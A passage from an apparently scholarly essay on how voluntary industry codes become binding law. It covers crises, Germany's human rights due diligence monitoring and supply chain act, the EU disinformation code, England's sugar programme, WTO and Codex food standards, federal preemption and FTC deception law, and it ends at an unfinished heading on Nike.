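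In *After Disaster*, Birkland found that outrage over the Exxon Valdez spill ended a fourteen-year stalemate over oil spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. But crises can get too much credit. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) points out that Congress and regulators had become more skeptical of nuclear power about five years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe ended the growth of American nuclear power.

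The most extensive comparison is *Policy Shock* (2017), a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) note that major rules can arrive without a crisis, as the American acid rain program did in 1990. They mostly chose crises that were followed by regulatory change, so the book cannot show how often crises produce laws.

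### Are laws written after crises badly designed?

Critics often argue that legislators act before anyone understands what went wrong and pass whatever proposals are at hand. Congress enacted the USA Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Birkland observes that many of its provisions had been on conservatives' wish lists for years. The official commission on the attacks was set up more than a year after them and reported in 2004. *Systematic Regulation* (2018) similarly argues that regulators under pressure produced ad hoc financial rules instead of a systematic design.

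Sarbanes-Oxley attracted the same criticism. The law professor Roberta Romano argued that Congress restricted auditors' consulting work with little debate, even though most existing research had found no link between that work and worse audits. Companies also complained about the cost of the internal-control audits, and Congress later exempted smaller firms from them. Another law professor, John Coffee, defended laws of this kind. He argued that investors are numerous and badly organized, so they can usually defeat industry lobbyists only when a crisis has angered the public. If he is right, legislatures that wait for a calmer moment will often pass no law.

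A quick vote is weak evidence of hasty drafting, because the text may be much older than the crisis. Reformers had debated independent oversight of auditors for decades, for example, before Congress took it up and acted within weeks. The greater danger is that an old proposal solves a different problem from the one the crisis exposed. DeLeo and colleagues caution that passing a law does not show that legislators have learned anything, since many such laws only give more money to existing programs.

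Wheatley received more than 60 written responses to his consultation, but his review was too quick to include a detailed study of alternatives to LIBOR. He did warn that banks made very few of the loans that many LIBOR rates were meant to measure. Regulation could discourage false estimates but could not increase this lending, which is largely why the British regulator ended most of the rates after 2021.

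In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) raises the option of permanent, independent bodies to investigate crises, like the US National Transportation Safety Board. Such a body would not have to spend months hiring staff and agreeing on its powers while public attention faded. Balleisen also recommends planning for later reviews, which would let legislators correct a rushed law without waiting for another disaster.

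### Why many crises end without a statute

After some crises, people never agree that a gap in the rules was to blame. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no visible damage, and the nuclear industry argued that its backup systems had worked. After American school shootings, journalists and politicians blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of school funding. Congress responded mainly with harsher penalties and money for school security, which it could enact more easily than controls on entertainment or changes to locally run schools.

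Opponents of a law can also wait for attention to fade. Birkland says they try to slow the debate until people consider the costs of acting, and a long inquiry can slow it even if its members are sincere. The Wheatley inquiry finished in thirteen weeks, while a suitable bill was before Parliament. If an inquiry reports years later, there may be no minister willing to sponsor its recommendations.

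Balleisen expects significant change to be more likely when the government has already worked on a reform that was blocked, the harm is severe, and there are clear villains and victims. It also helps if people think the same thing could happen to them, or if several crises occur close together. Enron and WorldCom fit this description well. But Balleisen adds that regulatory change often takes a decade or more, so a researcher who checks for a statute after two years may wrongly conclude that a crisis had no effect.

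Governments can also respond to a crisis without passing a new law. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014) lists options such as replacing officials, requiring more disclosure and relying on private bodies to monitor themselves. A scandal can therefore end in a revised code, as it did for most British newspapers after the Leveson inquiry into press conduct.

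## Official monitoring and documented noncompliance as triggers

A crisis exposes a failing code unexpectedly. Governments can also deliberately test whether a code is working by setting a target and a deadline and then checking what firms have done.

Evidence that firms are ignoring a code often does not lead to binding law. The FTC published poor results for American websites in 1998 and again in 2000, but Congress legislated only for children. A bad result is harder to ignore when a government has set a measurable target and a date, appointed an official monitor with access to data, promised to publish the findings, and announced what will happen if firms miss the target.

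### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Without a measurable target, the two sides can accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether a code has failed. If a code asks shops to "promote healthy food", for example, a retailer can point to a new shelf of salads, and nobody can show that this was too little.

Without a deadline, an industry can always ask for more time. A deadline also brings the subject back to ministers even when there has been no scandal.

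If a monitor has no access to companies' data, the companies decide what outsiders learn. Private groups that grade AI companies on their safety commitments have this problem because they depend largely on what the companies publish. An official monitor can have it too, if companies are free not to answer its questions.

Publication matters because a minister who opposes legislation has good reason to keep a bad result private. Once the result is published, opponents of a law have to explain it away.

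Announcing a consequence in advance links the monitoring result to a decision. Otherwise, a missed target only starts a debate about what to do, and opponents can argue for a revised code or another survey. The body that announces the consequence must also be able to carry it out. The European Commission threatened a law when it launched its 2011 pledge on women on company boards, but national governments held that law up for a decade.

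### Germany's 50% target

In December 2016 the German cabinet adopted a National Action Plan on business and human rights. In it, the government asked companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm to people in their own operations and supply chains, acting to prevent it and reporting on the results. A clothing retailer, for instance, would check whether the factories that sew its shirts employ children. The plan drew on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are also soft law.

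The plan listed five core elements: a published human rights policy, a procedure for identifying risks, measures to deal with them, reporting, and a way for people to complain. At least half of all companies based in Germany with more than 500 employees were to have all five by 2020. The Federal Foreign Office's final report, *Monitoring of the status of implementation of the human rights due diligence* (2020), calls the monitoring the first of its kind worldwide.

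If companies fell short, the plan committed the government only to considering further steps, which might include legislation. The commitment became much firmer in March 2018, when the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) formed a coalition. Their agreement stated that if a review in 2020 found voluntary action insufficient, "we will introduce appropriate legislation at the national level" and press for an EU-wide rule.

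That promise depended on an "effective and comprehensive" review, so anyone who wanted to avoid a law could either get thousands of companies to change their practices or influence how the government counted them.

### The dispute over how to count

The foreign ministry hired a consortium led by the audit firm EY to run the surveys. A committee of ten ministries had to approve the method by consensus, so any ministry could delay it.

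The consultants had planned to sort the surveyed companies into those that complied and those that did not. According to Human Rights Watch's *Germany* (2019), Germany's economics ministry wanted two more categories, for companies that complied partially and for those that planned to comply. Human Rights Watch warned that the survey could be used to avoid legislation.

State secretaries from the ministries settled the dispute on 5 July 2019, about three months behind schedule. Trade unions and campaign groups were unhappy with the outcome. In *Stellungnahme zum NAP-Monitoring* (CorA-Netzwerk, DGB, Forum Menschenrechte and VENRO, 2019), a joint statement published that month, they accused the economics ministry of pushing through the proposals of business associations against the will of all the other ministries on the committee. They had several specific complaints:

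- The new categories, for companies "on the right track" and companies "with implementation plans", would blur the line between passing and failing.
- A company that left questions blank would drop out of the count, whereas an earlier draft had treated it as failing.
- A company could explain why it had not met a requirement, as often as it liked, and still pass if the consultants accepted its reasons.
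- The ministries had dropped a planned comparison between companies that answered and companies that did not.

In its reply to questions from the Left party, *Monitoring des Nationalen Aktionsplans Wirtschaft und Menschenrechte* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2019), the government stated that the economics ministry wanted the survey to be as simple and easy to understand as possible, and that joint decisions by ten ministries protected the report from one-sided influence. But Initiative Lieferkettengesetz's *Wirtschaftslobby gegen Menschenrechte* (2020), a briefing by campaigners for a supply chain law, quotes a letter in which the economics minister, Peter Altmaier, thanked the chambers of commerce for their help in the negotiations and welcomed "significant improvements" to the questionnaire. The letter shows that Altmaier valued the lobbying, but not which changes resulted from it.

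### What the surveys found

The consultants used the first round, in 2018, to develop the questionnaire, and interviewed 30 companies and nine representatives of other interested groups. The next two rounds used random samples. Only the 2020 round counted towards the target.

| | 2019 round | 2020 round |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with more than 500 employees | 7,285 | 7,396 |
| Companies contacted | 3,325 | 2,254 |
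| Companies that answered | 465 (14%) | 455 (20%) |
| Complied with all five elements | 17–19% | 13–17% |
| Did not comply | 78–81% | 83–87% |
| Of all companies, non-compliers "on the right track" | 9–12% | 10–12% |
| Had plans to comply by the end of 2020 | 2–3% | Under 1% |

The results are ranges because the consultants weighted the answers in four ways to correct for differences between the companies that answered and those that did not. The Federal Foreign Office attributes the lower figure for 2020 to better data for the weighting, so the drop does not mean that companies had got worse.

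A response rate of 14% or 20% would normally be a serious weakness, especially as companies were reporting on themselves. The consultants checked the answers for contradictions and compared them with public sources, but did not inspect any company. They also kept companies anonymous, even from the government.

However, any error in the published compliance figures is probably an overestimate. Despite the July 2019 compromise, the consultants checked whether companies that had not answered had a public human rights policy. The Federal Foreign Office's summary of the 2019 round reports that such policies were far more common among companies that answered. The report on the next round, *Monitoring des Umsetzungsstandes* (Auswärtiges Amt, 2020), found the same pattern and concluded that the true share of compliers was possibly lower than the published range, but not higher.

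A rough calculation supports the main finding. If 15% of the 455 companies that answered in 2020 complied, about 59% of the 1,799 that did not answer would have had to comply for the whole sample to reach half. That is hard to believe, because those companies were less likely than the respondents even to have a policy.

Even if every company in the disputed categories (those on the right track or with a plan) had been counted, the 2020 result would have been 29% at most, still below the target. Companies missed the target mainly because fewer than a quarter of them had an adequate procedure for identifying risks, although more than half had adequate reporting and complaints procedures. Many looked for risks only in their own operations, not among their suppliers. The result would have fallen short under any scoring system that still required every company to identify risks adequately.

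The economics ministry's efforts therefore delayed the surveys but did not change the result. If the true figure had been closer to half, its changes could have determined whether Germany got a law.

### Why the threat did not make companies comply

German companies had more than two years' notice that the governing parties would legislate if voluntary action fell short, yet most did not act. Free-riding is a likely reason. About 3,700 companies had to comply to meet the target, so each company would pay the full cost of its own due diligence but barely change the chance of a law.

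Anonymity removed another reason to comply, because customers and campaigners could not find out which companies had not complied. Anonymity may still have been the right choice. The Federal Foreign Office feared that even fewer companies with poor practices would answer if the government could identify them.

Companies that had joined an industry initiative on human rights did better than average, but fewer than half of them complied. The initiatives may have helped, or companies that already cared about the issue may have been more likely to join.

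### From the result to the statute

In July 2020, before the official report was ready, the labour minister, Hubertus Heil, and the development minister, Gerd Müller, saw preliminary figures and declared that the coalition agreement now applied. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany*, a timeline of the monitoring, records that Chancellor Angela Merkel also backed a law. DW's *German firms ignore partners' human rights abuses* gives the early figure as 22%. The consultants presented the final range of 13–17% in August, which made the case for legislation a little stronger.

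Human Rights Watch's *German Economics Ministry Blocks Effective Supply Chains Law* (2020) describes how, even after the promise, the ministry that had delayed the surveys then delayed the bill. In *German Supply Chain Act makes corporate responsibility mandatory*, Boll recalls that nobody knew until the last moment whether the bill would pass before the election. Parliament passed it on 11 June 2021, in the second-to-last week of the session, with a broad majority that included some opposition votes.

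The act took effect in January 2023, although a new coalition agreed in 2025 to abolish it. It scores much higher than the plan on obligation and delegation, since companies have a legal duty and a federal agency can fine them. But it covers fewer companies, and its standards are less demanding. The plan covered all companies with more than 500 employees, about 7,400 of them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Germany* (2021), the government's bill would at first cover only companies with more than 3,000 employees, then about 3,600 companies when the threshold fell to 1,000 in 2024. The plan also expected companies to examine their whole supply chain, while the act requires regular checks only on a company's own operations and direct suppliers, and further checks when it learns of possible abuses elsewhere.

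*From voluntary to mandatory corporate accountability* (Weihrauch, Carodenuto and Leipold, 2023) draws on policy documents and interviews with 21 people involved in the debate. It concludes that the monitoring mechanism was the decisive strategy because it gave a law legitimacy and created an opportunity for its supporters. Campaigners and sympathetic politicians then used that opportunity to build a broad coalition, which included some companies.

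This is good evidence of how the law's supporters won, but weaker evidence that they would have lost without the surveys. Unions and campaign groups had demanded a law in 2019 whatever the surveys found, and a coalition that grew to 124 organizations was lobbying for one. The surveys probably mattered most for conservatives who had agreed to a law only if voluntary action failed. They had accepted the test and helped design it, so they could not easily dismiss the result.

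### The EU code on disinformation

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation had a review date and an official monitor, but no target. Google, Facebook, Twitter and Mozilla were among the companies that signed it in October 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. The signatories promised, among other things, to act against fake accounts and make political advertising more transparent. In an action plan published in December 2018, the European Commission called for an assessment after the code's first year and warned that regulation might follow if the results were unsatisfactory.

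National media regulators helped the Commission monitor the code. Their report, as quoted in Statewatch's *Assessment of the implementation of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, made three main criticisms: companies did not reveal enough about what they were doing, the commitments were too general, and too few companies had signed. The regulators suggested what PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Disinformation* calls a "co-regulatory backstop", a legal duty to back up the code.

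The Commission published its own evaluation, *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, in September 2020 (European Commission, 2020). It credited the code with making platforms more accountable and opening their policies to public scrutiny. But according to *Disinformation*, a press release from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), it judged the information platforms supplied insufficient. Digital Watch's *EU Commission assesses effectiveness of Code of Practice on Disinformation* lists further shortcomings, including the lack of shared definitions and of performance indicators to show whether the platforms' policies worked.

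German officials could report that companies had missed a numerical target, but officials monitoring the EU's disinformation code could report only that nobody could tell how well it was working. The most natural response was to improve the code. The Commission issued guidance on what a stronger version should contain, and in June 2022 a larger group of 34 signatories agreed to 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. The largest platforms had to report every six months, using agreed indicators. The new code was more precise, but it still bound signatories only weakly, and Twitter was able to leave in May 2023.

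The disinformation code got its legal force from a separate statute, the Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in October 2022. The act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks to society, including risks to elections and public debate, and it encourages codes of conduct as a way of meeting this duty. In February 2025 the Commission and a board of national regulators recognized the disinformation code as one of these codes, with effect from 1 July.

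Signing remains optional. But outside auditors now check every year whether large platforms that sign keep their commitments, and the Commission can treat the code as a benchmark when it judges whether those platforms have met their legal duty. Obligation therefore rose from low to medium. Platforms could still choose which commitments to accept. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments before the change took effect.

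The 2020 assessment clearly shaped the 2022 code, whose new indicators and reporting rules address its criticisms. Its influence on the Digital Services Act is harder to establish. The Commission proposed the act three months after the assessment, but it had promised such a law in 2019, and most of the act concerns other subjects, such as illegal content and online marketplaces. The EU would probably have passed it even if the assessment had been favorable. Monitoring seems to have led to a more precise code that regulators could attach to the act once it existed.

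### England's sugar programme

England's sugar reduction programme had a clearer target than the EU code and better data than the German surveys, but it did not lead to a general law. In August 2016 the government challenged food companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020, including 5% in the first year, in the products that contribute most to children's sugar intake, such as biscuits, breakfast cereals, yogurts and chocolate. Public Health England, a government agency, set guidelines for each type of food and measured progress against a 2015 baseline.

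The agency could check companies' efforts without relying on their own accounts. It combined commercial data on household purchases with each product's nutrition information to calculate the average sugar content, weighted by sales. Launching a low-sugar biscuit that few people bought would therefore barely improve a company's figure.

The reports showed a shortfall from the start. Retailers and manufacturers cut sugar by 2% in the first year, and the reduction had reached only about 3% by 2019 and 3.5% by 2020, less than a fifth of the target. Sugar fell by well over 10% in cereals and yogurts but hardly changed in chocolate and sweets.

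The government had said it would use other means if progress was insufficient, but had not said which or when. By the deadline, the prime minister who launched the programme had left office and the government was dealing with the COVID-19 pandemic. The government abolished Public Health England in 2021, and another part of the health department published the final results in December 2022, two years late.

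In July 2021, an independent review of food policy proposed a tax on sugar and salt used in processed food, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson responded coolly. Later governments restricted where shops display unhealthy food and how companies advertise and discount it. In 2025 ministers announced plans to make large food companies report how healthy their sales are, with targets to follow. But no law required food manufacturers in general to make the cuts they had failed to make voluntarily.

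By contrast, the government used the law to reduce sugar in soft drinks. It announced a levy on sugary drinks in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018, with higher rates for drinks containing more sugar. Between 2015 and 2020 the average sugar content of the drinks it covered fell by more than 40%. A levy on biscuits might not have worked as well, because manufacturers can replace sugar with sweeteners more easily in a drink than in a biscuit. Still, ministers had chosen to legislate on drinks before the voluntary programme began, and they did not do the same for food even after the programme produced poor results.

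### Comparing the three cases

| | Germany | EU code of 2018 | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50% of large companies | None | 20% less sugar |
| Date | 2020 | Review after one year | 2020 |
| Source of data | Companies' own answers | Platforms' own reports | Purchase and nutrition data |
| Published result | 13–17% | List of shortcomings | 3.5% |
| Announced consequence | Governing parties would legislate | Commission might propose regulation | Government would use other means |
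| What followed | Statute in 2021 | Stronger code in 2022, legal effect in 2025 | No general mandate |

Better measurement does not explain which countries legislated. England had the most reliable data and the most obvious failure but did not legislate, while Germany did, relying on a voluntary questionnaire that four out of five companies ignored. England's experience shows that a precise target, a deadline and a published failure do not guarantee a law.

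Official monitoring can lead to hard law even without a numerical target. In 1998, for example, Congress passed its children's privacy law after an FTC survey that was not tied to one.

The announced consequence fits the outcomes better. Germany's governing parties agreed in writing that failure would lead to legislation, so the SPD could accuse its partners of breaking their word if they refused to legislate. In England a single party governed for most of the period, so ministers who dropped the matter did not break an agreement with anyone who could bring down the government.

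Three cases are too few to show that the promise caused the German law. The laws would also have affected different people, since a sugar tax could raise food prices for millions of voters, while supply chain rules impose costs mainly on companies. The pandemic may have distracted British ministers more than German ones, although both governments reached their deadlines in the same year.

A firm promise may also be mainly a sign of existing support for a law. Parties that already want to legislate are more likely to make such a promise, and would be more likely to act even without a survey. The best test would be a code that came with an equally firm promise and whose firms met the target. If legislators then left the code voluntary, that would show that the measured result mattered. In Germany, a result of 55% would have shown whether the unions and campaigners who wanted a law regardless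 could have won one without evidence of failure.

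## Trade rules, state patchworks and firms that ask for law

A firm that sells in many places, or already follows a voluntary code, can gain from a binding rule. Some German companies supported the supply chain law that would bind them, and leading makers of household appliances had earlier asked the European Commission for binding rules. Trade treaties can also give a voluntary standard legal force years after it was written.

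### How food standards gained legal force

The FAO and the World Health Organization founded the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write international standards for food safety and labelling. For three decades governments were free to ignore these standards. In 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work under a set of treaties, two of which rely on international standards.

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as toxins and disease. It requires governments to base these rules on international standards where they exist, and an annex names the Codex Alimentarius Commission as the source for food safety. If a government's rule conforms to the standard, WTO judges presume that the rule is lawful. A government may choose a stricter rule if it has a scientific justification,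 but an exporting country that doubts the justification can bring a case. If the exporting country wins and the importer does not comply, the exporting country may eventually get permission to retaliate with trade sanctions.

Suppose Codex permits 10 micrograms of a veterinary drug per kilogram of beef. A country that adopts that limit is safe from challenge, but one that sets its limit at 2 may have to show why residues between 2 and 10 are a risk. A country with no limit faces little risk of challenge, because exporters do not complain about lax rules. The treaty therefore hardens Codex standards mainly as a check on strict regulation, and does much less to raise standards in countries that regulate weakly.

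The other treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, covers most remaining product rules, including many on labels. It requires governments to use relevant international standards "as a basis for" their regulations unless a standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective.

Klotz (2018), in *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius*, considers this fairly hard legalization and calls the standards de facto legally binding. Pereira, in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?*, argues more cautiously that the standards are not binding but take away national regulators' discretion. On the scale for firms' codes, that is a rise in obligation from low to medium. The standards get their legal force from the treaties, and a government can still depart from a standard if it has good enough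 reasons.

### What the sardine ruling decided

A dispute over canned sardines showed how much force an old voluntary standard had acquired. In 1978 Codex adopted a standard that covered 21 species but reserved the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, found mainly around Europe. Canners could sell the other species as "X sardines", where X was a country, a region, the species or its common name. In 1989 the European Communities (EC), later part of the EU, allowed only *Sardina pilchardus* to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru therefore could not sell its Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*, there even as "Peruvian sardines".

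Peru brought a WTO case in 2001 and won. The EC appealed, and the Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest tribunal, ruled in September 2002. Its report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2002), rejected the EC's main arguments:

- The EC argued that the treaty applied only to new regulations, and its own dated from 1989. The Appellate Body held that the duty also covered older regulations that were still in force.
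- The EC argued that only standards adopted by consensus counted. The judges pointed out that the treaty's definition of a standard leaves out the consensus requirement found in the technical guide on which it draws.
- The EC argued that it had used the Codex standard, since it too reserved the plain name for *Sardina pilchardus*. The judges replied that a government cannot pick out the parts it likes. A regulation that contradicts a relevant part of a standard does not use that standard as a basis.

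The EC also claimed that its rule did not concern other species. The judges compared this to saying that a minimum driving age of 16 does not concern anyone under 16.

The EC could still have kept its rule by showing that European shoppers understood "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*, because "Peruvian sardines" would then have misled them. The evidence did not establish this for most member states. After the first ruling, importing countries had to justify labelling rules stricter than Codex's, according to a July 2002 news item (FAO, 2002). On appeal, the Appellate Body shifted the burden to the complaining country, which must show that the Codex standard is effective and appropriate, but it agreed that Peru had done so. The two sides settled in July 2003, according to USTR's *Trade Description of Sardines*, a case summary from the US trade office. The EU now lets canners sell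 other species as "sardines" if they add the species' scientific name.

The 1978 labelling rule gained legal effect through a separate treaty signed 16 years later, without anyone rewriting the rule to make it binding. European governments then lost a case over the 1978 text, which they had treated as voluntary when they wrote their own rule.

### How legal force changed the standard-setters

If a standard can decide a trade dispute, governments have more reason to fight over its wording. Klotz collected attendance data from more than 850 Codex committee meetings between 1963 and 2015 and found that after 1995 more countries and organizations took part and sent larger delegations. This fits the theory, but the data are descriptive. Food trade was growing anyway, and governments could have anticipated the change during the trade talks, which began in 1986.

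Votes on particular drugs are more direct evidence. The United States, Brazil and Canada wanted Codex to set a permitted residue level for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains that a Codex limit would help them challenge stricter importers, such as China. In 2012, after years of stalemate, members adopted the limit by 69 votes to 67. The American delegation welcomed the result in its report (USDA, 2012) but said that voting should be a rare exception to consensus.

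In 2005 Codex abolished its procedure for governments to give notice that they voluntarily accepted a standard. Suppan, an analyst at the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, described the challenges this left for consumer groups and officials who wanted the standards to be more than possible evidence in trade disputes.

WTO law may also be softer than the sardine ruling suggests. Opinio Juris' *Firm Whites and Runny Yolks in WTO Law* (2010), a reply to Shaffer and Pollack, accepts that the treaty and later rulings hardened Codex standards but compares WTO law to a medium-boiled egg. In 2006, for example, a panel ruling on European delays in approving genetically modified crops found mostly procedural faults and avoided deciding whether the crops were safe. A firm ruling was easier in the sardine case, which concerned labels for canned fish.

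### Why carmakers accepted federal law

Differing local laws within a country can lead firms to ask the central government for a national law. Legal scholars call this defensive preemption. The firms would prefer no regulation, but they would rather have one national rule than many local ones, provided that it overrides them.

The classic account is a 1985 article by Elliott, Ackerman and Millian on how American environmental law became federal. According to DeShazo and Freeman's summary in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, the car and soft coal industries helped bring about the first significant federal air pollution laws. Both industries sought uniform federal standards to preempt state laws that were inconsistent and growing stricter.

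In 1965 Congress told a federal department to set emission standards for new vehicles. EBSCO's *Congress Passes the Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act* mentions pressure from state governments and growing evidence that cars caused the smog in cities such as Los Angeles. The car industry got its express preemption clause two years later, in the Air Quality Act of 1967.

According to Leske's *A Closer Look at Green Mountain Chrysler v. Crombie*, Congress let only California apply for a waiver, because the state had unusually bad air and had already begun to regulate. Other states could later adopt California's standards, but only if they copied them exactly and gave carmakers at least two years' notice. Manufacturers therefore had to design for at most two sets of standards, not the "fifty-one separate sets of emissions control requirements" they had feared.

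In a hypothetical example, a carmaker must spend 10 to redesign its cars for each state that adopts its own rule, while meeting a stricter federal rule would cost 30. If the federal rule replaced the state rules, it would be cheaper for the carmaker once more than three states had adopted their own.

| States with their own rule | Cost with no federal law | Cost if federal law replaces state rules | Cost if federal law adds to state rules |
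|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 30 | 80 |

The carmaker opposes a federal law when it faces two state rules, but when it faces five, it will accept a preemptive federal law that costs it up to 50. Legislators can use that willingness to obtain stricter duties. The carmaker will never accept a federal law that leaves the state rules in place. Firms that ask for preemption, as AI companies have done in the dispute over state AI laws, are likewise offering to accept federal duties in exchange for relief from state rules.

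Preemption clauses are common in federal law. In Senate testimony, Untereiner (2007) cited a survey that counted about 439 significant preemption statutes between 1789 and 1992, and argued that businesses usually far prefer a single federal rule. The count does not show how many of these statutes firms had requested, or what duties the firms accepted in exchange.

A single state can start the process that turns a voluntary code into law. Once a few states have passed their own statutes, an industry that successfully defended its code in the national legislature may begin asking that legislature for a national statute.

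### When demand from both sides is not enough

DeShazo and Freeman argue that state laws also lead supporters of regulation to seek a federal law, since a few states cannot solve a national problem alone. They call the point at which both firms and supporters of regulation want a federal law the "regulatory sweet spot". Writing about climate change in 2007, they expected Congress to pass a law soon, probably with a cap on emissions and tradable permits.

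The House of Representatives approved a bill to put a national price on carbon in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston, 2014) attributes this to differences in how states generated electricity. Most relied on coal or natural gas, so a price on carbon would have put them at a disadvantage against the few with plenty of hydroelectric or nuclear power. A patchwork of state laws can make everyone want a national rule but leave them divided over its content, much like countries choosing between two product standards.

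### Firms that want their rivals bound

The appliance makers wanted a law for the simpler reason that competitors were ignoring their voluntary agreements. Suppose two firms each sell 100 units at a price of 10. Each unit costs 7 to make, and only one firm follows a voluntary code, which adds 1 per unit. The compliant firm earns 2 per unit, or 200 in total, while the free-rider earns 300. The free-rider then cuts its price to 9.50 and takes 40 of the compliant firm's sales.

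| Situation | Compliant firm's profit | Free-rider's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code, free-rider undercuts | 120 | 350 |
| Law binds both, with 10 each in reporting costs | 190 | 190 |
| Neither follows the code | 300 | 300 |

The law raises the compliant firm's profit by 70, even though it adds paperwork. But the firm would earn most if it dropped the code as well. It has a lasting reason to ask for a law only if it cannot easily drop the code, perhaps because a large customer insists on it or the firm has already rebuilt its factory. This may be why some leading firms lobby for regulation while others quietly let a code lapse.

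A compliant firm may also want a law that does more than equalize costs. If the free-rider needed expensive new equipment to comply, it might leave the market, and the compliant firm could take its customers. Legislators therefore have reason to check whether a proposed rule protects the public or just describes one company's technology.

Johnston thinks a regional version of this motive helped produce the Clean Air Act of 1970. Voters in older industrial states wanted cleaner air, so firms there faced local controls anyway. Federal minimum standards imposed costs on their competitors in less developed states, and industry and labor in the older states supported them. The more familiar explanation is that states feared a race to the bottom, in which each would weaken its rules to attract factories. Both accounts predict federal minimums, but they differ over whether states were reluctant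 to regulate on their own. Johnston argues that states with a pollution problem were already regulating.

### How strict rules spread from large markets

A law abroad can also lead a firm to support regulation at home. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). When a large, rich market adopts a strict product standard, foreign firms redesign their products to keep selling there. Once they have paid for the redesign, the same standard at home costs them little and burdens competitors that do not export. In the 1980s, for example, German carmakers that already met American emission limits had less to lose from strict European limits than French and Italian makers of small cars did.

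The law professor Anu Bradford extended the argument in "The Brussels Effect" (2012). She argues that one jurisdiction can set rules for much of the world if it has a large market, the capacity to regulate and a preference for strict rules, and if it regulates targets that cannot move away, such as consumers. It must also be cheaper for firms to make one version of a product for every market than several. This last condition often fails. A cannery can easily print a separate label for Europe, so the European sardine rule had little chance of spreading this way.

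Bradford distinguishes two stages. Companies first follow the strict rule worldwide because it is convenient, though they do so voluntarily outside the regulating jurisdiction. Some then lobby other governments to adopt the rule. Only this second stage counts as hardening, and it is less certain, because a company that already complies everywhere may not think a law at home is worth lobbying for.

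California's record is strong but somewhat misleading evidence for these theories. Leske reports that federal regulators later adopted many of the state's standards, and that about a dozen states copied its 2005 limits on greenhouse gases from cars. But federal law let those states choose only between the federal standard and California's. Carmakers sued in California and Vermont to block the stricter California standard rather than lobbying for it, and they lost the Vermont case in 2007.

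### Do common rules end up weak?

Critics of harmonization fear that countries will settle on whatever the least willing government accepts. This fear has some basis in the WTO treaties, because matching an international standard is legally safer than exceeding it. But the food safety agreement allows countries to exceed the standard, and in 2008 the Appellate Body told judges to defer more to European rules on hormones in meat. The EU also kept its ban on ractopamine after losing the Codex vote. Poorer countries with fewer scientists and trade lawyers may find it harder to defend a strict rule.

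The direction also depends on what a rule regulates. A strict product rule applies to imports, so foreign firms must meet it or give up the market. A rule about how factories operate usually applies only to factories inside the country and can put them at a disadvantage. The upward pressure Vogel describes is therefore stronger for rules on car exhaust than for rules on factory smoke.

Preemption is a more immediate danger because a weak federal law can displace strong state laws on the day it takes effect. Suppose five states with 30% of the country's cars cut emissions from those cars by 80%, which lowers national car emissions by 24%. A federal rule that replaces the state laws and cuts emissions by 40% everywhere is better, but one that cuts them by 20% is worse and also prevents a sixth state from joining the five. If the weak federal rule copies an industry's own code, the code has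 become hard law even though the law as a whole now requires smaller cuts.

In *Climate Legislation Federalism Choices*, the Center for Progressive Reform said the biggest risk of a federal climate law was probably that it would be too lax. The Center wanted states to keep their powers, partly because the possibility of state action would keep pressure on Congress to improve the law. *Motor Vehicle Air Pollution*, a 1970 law review article, had made a similar complaint about the carmakers' clause, calling it misguided and urging its abolition. But it conceded that, with the technology of the time, state agencies could have done little about car emissions anyway.

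Legislators can reduce the danger by writing the federal rule as a minimum that states may exceed, but firms then lose the uniformity that made them willing to accept it. California's waiver is a compromise, since it limits carmakers to two standards and lets one state regulator go further, but only while the federal government allows it. In June 2025 Congress and the president revoked the waivers for three of California's newer vehicle rules, and the state sued to restore them.

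## Lawsuits and courts as triggers

Courts can give a voluntary code some legal force by treating a company's broken promise to follow it as deception, or by using the code to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The risk of such lawsuits can also lead an industry to ask legislators for a statute that defines its duties and limits its liability.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

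Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the law the FTC used against GeoCities, bans deceptive business practices in the United States. Under a 1983 FTC policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that consumers lost money.

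Section 5 requires companies to tell the truth about whether they follow a code, but doesn't require them to keep following it. Suppose a toy maker signs an industry code and advertises that an outside laboratory tests all its toys. If it stops the tests but keeps the advertisement, the FTC has a good case, because parents care about safety when they choose toys. The case would be much weaker if the company had said only that it "cares deeply about safety", because nobody can prove that false. If the company publicly withdraws its promise before it stops the tests, it has probably deceived nobody.

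Only the FTC can sue under section 5. It usually settles with the company through an order that bans the deception, often for 20 years, and it can seek fines if the company breaks the order. Other companies may read the order as a warning, but it binds only the company that agreed to it.

### Nike's statements about its factories

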